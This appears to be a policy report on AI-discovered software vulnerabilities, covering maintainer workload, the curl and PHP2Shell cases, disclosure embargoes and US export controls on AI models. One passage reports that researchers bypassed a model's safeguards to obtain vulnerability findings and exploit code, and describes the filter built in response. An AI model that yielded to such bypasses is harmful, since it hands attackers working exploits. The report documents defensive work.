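The Linux kernel's developers treat minor flaws in almost the opposite way. Since 2024 they have issued their own CVE numbers, assigning one to nearly any fix that might affect security, because almost any kernel fault could be exploitable on some machine. Tom's Hardware has reported nearly 2,000 CVEs for a single release. This policy spares the developers long arguments about severity but leaves every distributor and user to work out which entries matter. It doesn't reduce the work of fixing flaws, such as the hundreds still unpatched after OpenAI's run.

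### Three ways to give maintainers AI help

In OpenAI's Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits check the findings before maintainers see them. The engineers first ask each project what help it wants, such as testing, patches or better release tools, and they write fixes in the form the project prefers. OpenAI says maintainers still decide which patches to use and how to disclose flaws.

In its first week, the programme covered 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* counted 64 publicly proposed changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37, and 51 reported problems, of which they had fixed 19. Not all the changes were security fixes, and the firm thought its best contributions might have been other kinds of improvement. It also reported flaws privately to aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.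 A project with enough active maintainers can evidently keep up with a good set of reports.

Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl and delivered a list of 22 issues. A few days later, curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's letter of 12 June. The list was not meant to contain only vulnerabilities, but even carefully checked results left curl's team with a lot to work through.

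The main drawback is that skilled engineers are scarce. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the initial effort, and more than 30 projects joined, with a growing waiting list. Anthropic had more than 680 projects to deal with, and in October it offered maintainers a way to skip the human check.

Maintainers who sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner receive regular free scans by the company's strongest models, and the reports go directly to them. They can specify what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. A project can pause the reports or leave the service. An unchecked finding has no publication deadline, but a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms it through its normal process (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

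Before the launch, professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, in 48 projects. They accepted 85 under Anthropic's usual standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports one of the most widely used encryption libraries, said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued working exploits because they let an engineer verify a flaw immediately.

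The results for curl were less impressive. The project joined after Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in its code, and on 5 November it received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The model had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg published the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
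| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the model recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that contained the very vulnerability the model was warning about. A maintainer who accepted the change without checking it would have introduced that vulnerability into curl.

The two results are compatible. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while curl had mostly minor flaws left to find after years of scrutiny. Curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. The model found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a vulnerability in 11%. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to use the word "vulnerability", and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

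According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible because unchecked reports would only add to an overwhelmed team's burden. But it means the projects in the most trouble still depend on the slow, human-checked route, where thousands of findings are waiting.

In the third arrangement, projects run AI tools themselves. Curl uses AI to analyse its code and to review proposed changes, in addition to human review. Stenberg (2026) wrote of these reviews in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, "They help us, they don't replace us." The project can decide when to run a tool and which warnings to ignore, and it doesn't have to tell outsiders how many false alarms the tool produced. It can also catch a mistake before release, when there is nothing to disclose.

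The Apache Software Foundation has started scanning its many projects itself. Its security team had received Mythos scans of two projects and found them specific enough to be useful, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. Outsiders were also sending Apache more and more AI-generated reports. Running its own scans lets the foundation find some of the same flaws first, but a donation from Anthropic made the work possible. If a project relies on donated access, it controls its scans only as long as the supplier provides the model or the project can switch to another.

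Maintainers can refuse a change in all three arrangements. The arrangements differ more in who sets the priorities. With Patch the Planet, the project and the engineers agree on priorities at the start. With OSS Scanner, Anthropic decides which projects qualify and how often it scans them, and the maintainers sort the results. A project with its own tools sets all its priorities, provided somebody has time to run the tools.

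Trail of Bits has advice for maintainers who receive too many reports. Simple AI tools can already spot most duplicates, especially when they compare the affected lines of code. Judging severity is harder, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless they are told what the project considers dangerous. When the engineers gave their models the security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, false positives fell sharply. Any project can write such a document once and use it with all three kinds of help.

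### Who pays, and who has to act?

Most of the new support from AI companies is access to their own products, such as Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which provides credits for open-source work. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the fund will support organisations that patch current flaws in widely used projects or automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI gives projects ChatGPT subscriptions, credits and, for some, its security tool. It also provides the Trail of Bits engineers, who are probably more useful to a tired maintainer than product access.

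Credits are useful for work a model can do, such as drafting a patch or matching duplicates, but they don't pay a volunteer to spend a day deciding whether the patch is right. Money for people can come through shared bodies such as Alpha-Omega, which works with Anthropic to help maintainers sort incoming reports. Anthropic also supports Akrites and Gold Eagle, two joint efforts to coordinate fixes. Germany's government-funded Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance of widely used open-source software and has supported curl.

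The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that the developers of these models must do more, because they are finding flaws faster than anyone can triage them. One objection is that the AI companies didn't write the faulty code, and finding its flaws helps everyone who uses it. Stenberg made a related point about the 45 findings, which he thought someone else would probably have reported if Anthropic hadn't. But the companies choose how quickly to send reports and whether to check them first, and those choices determine how much unpaid work they cause. Anthropic also says that much of its own infrastructure depends on the projects it scanned, so it benefits directly from the repairs.

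Businesses that sell products containing open-source code benefit too, and European Union (EU) law is starting to put obligations on them. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (TNW, 2026). A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send further details within 72.

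Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to choose components carefully, including free ones, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period. If a manufacturer finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. For the bank's payment service, this duty would fall on the company that sold the product, even though a volunteer wrote the compression library inside it.

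The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but it can't be fined for breaking these rules. A volunteer who publishes a library without earning money from it is not a manufacturer and has none of these duties.

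The Act therefore places responsibility on the companies that sell the software, which seems fair, but it doesn't require them to pay the maintainer. It could also increase the number of reports, since several manufacturers may find the same flaw in the same library. The duty to share fixes should make those reports more useful than most of the ones curl gets, provided the patches are good enough to accept.

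### How much is the final say worth?

Curl is evidence that maintainers can still use their formal authority under great pressure, though some people worry that this authority means little if nobody has time to read submissions. Curl's team rejected 40 of Anthropic's 45 vulnerability claims, spotted the harmful suggestion, limited the number of changes people could propose and rewrote its disclosure policy. No AI company overruled any of these decisions.

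Curl has much less control over its timetable. It can reject a patch, but it can't control how many reports arrive or prevent another body from issuing a CVE for a real flaw. Shorter publication deadlines, such as Anthropic's coming 30-day limit for serious flaws, add to the pressure. A maintainer who misses a deadline still controls the code, but attackers may learn about the flaw before a fix exists. That risk gives maintainers a strong reason to accept a ready-made patch after a quick look.

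A quick review is especially risky when the contributor hasn't understood the patch either. Contributors used to work out what was wrong before sending a fix, at least normally, but if an agent wrote the change and its owner merely passed it on, the maintainer is the first person to think about it. Recording which changes a second maintainer has read in full would be a useful safeguard, because the number of accepted patches doesn't show how closely anyone examined them.

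New helpers can relieve the pressure on maintainers, as curl's newcomers seem to be doing. But the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor was also a helpful newcomer. An overloaded project needs more people with authority over its code just when it has the least time to get to know them.

The difficulty is greatest for a project like the compression library in the bank's payment service, which one person maintains in the evenings. That maintainer has no security team to help handle ten reports a day, may have to wait for a place in Patch the Planet, and is not the intended user of OSS Scanner. If a serious report arrives with a plausible patch, the maintainer can merge it without fully understanding it or leave it until there is time to study it. The maintainer still decides, but either choice exposes the bank to risk.

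## What happens between a fix and its installation?

A published fix protects only the machines where someone has installed it. The others can be in more danger for a time, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

Before the maintainer of the bank's compression library publishes a fix, an attacker has to search the whole library for a flaw without knowing whether there is one. Once the fix is published, anyone can compare the old and new versions and see which few lines changed. If the new lines check the stated size of a file, the old version evidently lacked that check. The attacker still has to work out how to reach that code from outside and build an exploit, which used to take an expert days or weeks. AI models can now do much of this work, in some cases within hours.

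Suppose a project publishes a fix on day 0, and three organisations install it on days 1, 14 and 90. The table shows how many days each organisation goes without the fix while a working exploit exists.

| Organisation updates on | Exploit ready on day 30 | Exploit ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 days exposed | 0 days exposed |
| Day 14 | 0 days exposed | 13 days exposed |
| Day 90 | 60 days exposed | 89 days exposed |

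The faster exploit matters most to the organisation that takes two weeks to test an update. It used to finish testing 16 days before the exploit appeared, and now it is exposed for almost the whole test. The slowest organisation was already exposed, and its period of exposure grows by about half. Attacks are possible during these periods, but attackers may never target a particular organisation.

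### Do private disclosure periods still work?

The private phase of coordinated disclosure is often called an embargo. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml programming language's compiler, argued in August 2026 that AI makes embargoes much less useful in open projects. Willison (2026) quoted his account of a patch that developers had shared for discussion. They would normally discuss it for a few days and release the fix within a week or two. About ten minutes after they shared the patch, somebody was already probing Madhavapeddy's website for the kind of flaw it fixed.

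Madhavapeddy also found that his AI agents could work out the exploit when he told them only roughly what the problem was. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough. An open project reveals many such hints while it prepares a fix, for instance when its developers suddenly rewrite one obscure file. If attackers can reconstruct a flaw from a hint, an embargo mainly keeps ordinary users from learning about it. Madhavapeddy's remedy, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), is to patch and release faster.

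His evidence is striking but limited. The probes show that someone was watching the public code, but they don't show that anyone broke in, and a maintainer probably knows better than most attackers what to ask an agent. The ten-minute case also began with a patch that was already public, so it supports keeping unfinished fixes private at least as much as it supports his case against embargoes. The experiment with a vague hint is stronger evidence against embargoes, because rumours can leak from a private process too.

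Others had reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. In April, Jeremy Stanley wrote in a message archived by Openwall (2026) that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also thought nobody should use a language model to write the patch or the description while a flaw was still secret. In May, another message in the archive listed the Linux kernel and three DNS-server projects, whose software looks up internet addresses, among those that seemed to agree.

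One poster on the oss-sec mailing list objected that it matters how someone found the flaw. If a small model running on a Mac Mini found it, thousands of people could do the same tomorrow. If an AI company found it in a very expensive search, an embargo may still give defenders some time. But prices keep falling, so a flaw that is expensive to find when the embargo starts may be cheap to find before it ends.

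A more practical objection to short deadlines is that maintainers need time to write a good fix, which is why some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If a deadline passes with no fix, publishing the vulnerability exposes everyone who uses the software, including organisations that would have installed a fix on the first day. Embargoes also give distributors and hosting companies time to prepare, so that many users can get the fix as soon as it is public.

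Details of a flaw are customarily withheld for a time after the patch is released, around 45 days according to Anthropic in May. This delay does little to protect users of open-source software if a model can infer the details from the patch. The case for secrecy is stronger before a fix exists, and depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

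PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. Both were in parts of PHP that nearly every request to a website uses.

The developers had seen the first signs of one flaw two years earlier, in 2024, when one of them was repairing a fault from PHP's first outside security audit in years and noticed a problem in how PHP handled running out of memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explained why nobody fixed it. The security team considered several solutions, but each would have broken existing software, created a new way to crash servers or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on one. Nobody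 had found a way to exploit the problem, so other work came first. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

AI-assisted audits then showed how dangerous the problem was. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026), OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped Calif identify one of the flaws. The cloud security company Wiz found its first PHP flaw on 19 August, using its own tool along with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to Wiz's timeline, quoted by Willison, the company showed within two days that the attack worked against Drupal and WordPress, two of the most popular website-building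 systems.

Wiz reported its findings on 24 August and, according to its timeline, PHP acknowledged them and began a coordinated fix only on 21 September. The PHP Foundation says the fix had been its security staff's top priority since 11 August. Both accounts could be true if the team was too busy with the repair to answer everyone who sent a report. It was also receiving far more reports than before, and between July and mid-October it worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

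The plan was to give the biggest web hosts the fixes first and then publish on 22 October. The two CVE numbers began circulating online on the afternoon of 20 October, and the PHP team moved the release up to 14:00 UTC the next day. The team reserved the right to publish even sooner if details leaked or attacks began, according to Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026). It released the fixes at about 13:30. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

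For most of a day, website owners knew that two critical flaws existed but had no fix. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the team that protects the EU's institutions, warned that every version since PHP 5 could be affected and suggested isolating websites that couldn't be patched immediately. Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged operators to take unpatched systems offline. Dutch authorities, the European Patent Office and the operator of a Finnish state job site restricted their services.

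InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described how many operators first had to spend the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked, much as organisations had done with Log4j five years before.

At least one attacker had been ahead of them. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked and four days before the fix. Whittaker (2026) suggested in *PHP had a rough week for security* that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If an exploit exists four days before the fix, the three organisations in the earlier example are exposed for 5, 18 and 94 days, and even an organisation that installs the fix immediately on release is exposed for four days.

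Attack attempts rose sharply after the fix came out, but few succeeded. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to record attacks, counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Only two had broken into its vulnerable decoys, both from the same address on the morning of 28 October. A few days earlier, the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had noted successful attacks on another researcher's decoys. He thought the public exploits didn't work, while Calif and Trail of Bits had working ones and kept them private. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of those known to be under attack.

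Reports of real victims are harder to assess. On 28 October, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. A week later, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the exploit as "ravaging" servers, which goes well beyond the other evidence. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* is closer to what others saw in late October. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacking, admitted that it hadn't come.

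In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the response had been an overreaction. It probably wasn't on 20 October, because officials had only a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, with no technical details and no fix. The later calm doesn't show whether the response was excessive, because the big hosts had received the fixes early and the flaws were hard to exploit, and nobody can say how much each factor helped. Other flaws are much easier to exploit. After a set of WordPress flaws was disclosed in July 2026, researchers published exploits almost immediately, and Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes several attackers using them successfully.

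The PHP case offers evidence for both sides of the dispute over embargoes. Three teams found the same underlying fault within two weeks, and an attacker may have found it too, so secrecy was protecting PHP's users less than it once would have. But the fix took 71 days from Calif's report. A strict 30-day limit would have meant publication on 10 September, before OpenAI had finished reporting ways to exploit the flaw. A deadline might have forced the PHP team to choose a solution sooner, though, and two years without a deadline had produced no fix. The old 90-day limit looks about right for a flaw this hard to repair, but a simple missing check needs much less time.

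On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same attack path. Website owners who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

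### Attacks with AI in autumn 2026

The PHP flaws became public during a wider rise in attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but were not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

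Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show which ones, or whether the attackers used unpatched flaws or stolen passwords. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

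Attackers can use AI to exploit known flaws faster or to discover new ones, and the official evidence is mostly about known flaws. If ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the British cases, few of them can have relied on flaws that had no fix. The attempt on PHP on 17 October may be an example of discovery, but nobody has shown that the attacker used AI or found the flaw without a leak. For now, then, an organisation can remove most of the added danger by installing existing fixes quickly. That could change if attackers start finding new flaws as readily as Calif and Wiz did.

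### Who cannot update quickly?

Some organisations are slow to install fixes because they are careless, but others have good reasons. A chemical plant or power station may run for months without a break, and its operators can often install updates only during a planned shutdown. They must also check that the new software still controls the machinery safely. A hospital usually can't alter the software in a scanner or an infusion pump itself, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to test and supply an update, and then take the device out of use to install it.

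Embedded devices, which have a computer built in for one job, are easy to forget. Sanabria pointed out that PHP runs in twelve-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and many company appliances with a web page for their settings, and that the owners may not know it's there. He advised patching public websites first and considered the other devices low-risk as long as outsiders couldn't reach them. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help with a firewall, which has to be exposed to the internet.

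Abandoned software may never get a fix. The PHP project released its October updates for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but CERT-EU had warned about every version since PHP 5, which dates from 2004. Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers ran outdated versions. These servers belong in a row of the table above where no update arrives. Their owners could move to a supported version, which might break an old website, or hope that somebody else had adapted the fix for their version.

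All these owners can still reduce the risk by disconnecting a device from the internet, restricting who can reach it, or filtering out known attacks before they reach it. Anthropic recommended measures of this kind in May, including safer default settings and detailed logs, because they don't depend on one patch arriving in time. They also have drawbacks. The public bodies that closed their websites in October protected them from attackers, but also stopped people from using the services.

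### The power to push an update

When an exploit may follow a fix within hours, anyone who can update machines without asking their owners has a large advantage. The PHP team therefore planned its disclosure around the biggest web hosts, telling them early because they could protect the most websites. The company behind Laravel, a popular set of tools for building PHP websites, was also working directly with the PHP Foundation to get the fix into its own hosting services. A small business that ran its own server learned about the flaws at the same time as the general public and attackers.

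Giving only some companies early notice was reasonable, since each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. But it gives customers a reason to move to large hosts and to cloud providers that update automatically. The people who decide who gets early notice can also influence which companies look safest. Owners who accept automatic updates give up the power to refuse a bad one.

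A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, showed how much damage a bad update can do. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a new data file to its security program on customers' Windows computers. The program was built to handle 20 pieces of information but the file referred to a 21st, so the program read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many could no longer start normally to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

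The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker and no AI. Customers could choose to run an older version of the program, but data files went to everyone at once regardless of that setting. An attacker who controlled such an update channel could do much more damage. Slow updating had helped to contain the XZ Utils backdoor.

Suppliers can reduce the danger by updating in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed, and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have gone down instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised staged releases and more customer control. If the whole process takes a day, the last customers are exposed for one extra day, far less than the bank's month of testing. But some customers still have to go first, and if every bank and hospital asks for a place in the last group, the first group will contain few computers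 like theirs. A fault that affects only their systems will then show up when the update reaches all of them at once.

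## How do governments use, secure or cut off access?

Governments want the strongest AI models to protect their own systems, and they have legal power over the companies that make them. In June 2026 the US government used that power to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly identify its foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the American companies it had chosen as defenders.

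### A blacklisted supplier that agencies still wanted

The Pentagon, officially the Department of War, disagreed with Anthropic early in 2026 over the use of Anthropic's models in classified work. Anthropic bars customers from using them for mass surveillance or to develop fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the Pentagon found those terms too vague and wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". In February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered companies working with the military to remove Anthropic's software from that work. The government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

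The rest of the government could still buy from Anthropic. After the company announced Mythos Preview in April, agencies began asking the White House budget office whether they could use it. The model could help the Departments of Energy and the Treasury look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system they are responsible for protecting. One official told Axios that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic". Another accused the company of using "fear tactics" about the model to win friends in government.

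The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government systems and spies on foreign communications, was among the users of Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating a company by contract gives enormous power to the negotiating agency. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by someone else's failed negotiation.

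The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October the company sought a rehearing, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

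The majority's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers. Any developer that runs a model on its own computers can change what the model does, and any company that sends automatic updates can change what its software does. A government that wants to avoid this risk has to itself run a fixed copy of the model and decide when to replace it.

### The White House objection of April 2026

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which roughly 50 could already use. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, gave two reasons. Officials worried about misuse, and had some grounds to, since a group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They also reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120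 organisations without making the model less useful to the government.

Anthropic denied the second point. A spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about admitting more organisations were collaborative. Both sides may have been partly right, because a company can have enough capacity for 120 customers on most days and still be unable to guarantee the government priority at the busiest times. Neither side published figures that would settle the question.

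If officials did make the capacity argument, they were putting the government's own use of the model ahead of 70 organisations that wanted to check their software. Some of that use may have been espionage, since the reports do not say what the NSA was doing with Mythos.

The objection had no legal force and delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most. On 2 June Anthropic admitted around 150 more organisations, twice as many as it had planned in April. In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, Uren (2026) had meanwhile advised the government to watch and learn for a while before imposing strict rules.

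### The export controls of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June relied mostly on cooperation. It tasked the NSA director with deciding, after classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licences for new AI models.

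Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used older export laws to require Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. His letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

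| Date | Fable 5, the public model | Mythos 5, the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to everyone | Anthropic releases it to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Government withdraws the controls | Government withdraws the controls |
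| 1 July | Back worldwide | Available to the selected US organisations |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public model, therefore became available again first. Customers of the public model waited 19 days in all.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models'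 reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner worldwide.

Treating remote use as an export was also new. Someone in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives only the answer, not the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

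The department regularly sends private letters like this to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, some people suspected that it had singled out Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. Just Security argued that the government would end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how a company could remove it.

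The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

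On that evidence, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and one harmless bypass doesn't show that the next will be harmless. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. The government had to judge how much worse a later bypass could be, and it has never published its judgement.

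Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, but he declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that letters like this one do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

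To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts ordinary programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, while Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew the controls completely. Lutnick was legally correct, since nobody needed a licence any more. But the government kept its influence over foreign access, because Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was coordinating with the government about when its other partners could have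 it.

Other developers also have reason to cooperate. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the executive order's voluntary route. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were.

The government may intervene more often than these cases suggest. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approved of how the government handled the encryption findings described below.

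### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Cryptography also protects software updates. A computer often accepts an update only if it carries the supplier's valid digital signature, so an attacker who could forge signatures could deliver malicious code as a patch.

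VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

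In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but announced no pause. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing accounts of its request. The public evidence for the request therefore consists of journalists' reports.

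A pause would give organisations time to switch to the newer standards. The NSA issued a public warning and guidelines for that switch in the first days of December, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But two companies found these weaknesses independently, so a third party might too, and a pause at American companies would not prevent that. If the research continued only under NSA supervision, an agency whose work includes breaking codes would also be among the first to learn of each new weakness.

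### Should a government fix a flaw or keep it?

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in the compression library used by the bank's payment service. It can tell the maintainer, but because everyone runs the same software, the fix will also protect the foreign governments that the NSA spies on. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems, leaving the bank exposed to anyone else who finds it. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) describes this as a choice between defence and offence.

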